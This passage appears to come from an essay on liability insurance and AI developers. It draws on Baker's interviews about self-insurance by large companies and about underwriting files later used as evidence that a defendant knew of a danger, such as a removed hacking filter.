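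Baker's interviews also raise doubts about how much large companies care about losing cover. He heard that most drug companies had bought no commercial liability insurance for their products in at least ten years. Others insured themselves through subsidiaries, although two former insurance executives pointed out that outside insurers still back some of those subsidiaries. The threat of losing a policy can't deter an AI developer that chooses to carry its own risk, and a ban on insuring punitive damages wouldn't change what that developer pays, because it would already be paying them itself.

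Companies that do buy insurance create a record when they apply. One plaintiffs' lawyer told Baker that an insurer's underwriting file had helped prove that a defendant knew about the danger. If a developer tells an insurer why its hacking filter matters and later removes the filter, the families' lawyers may find that explanation in the file.
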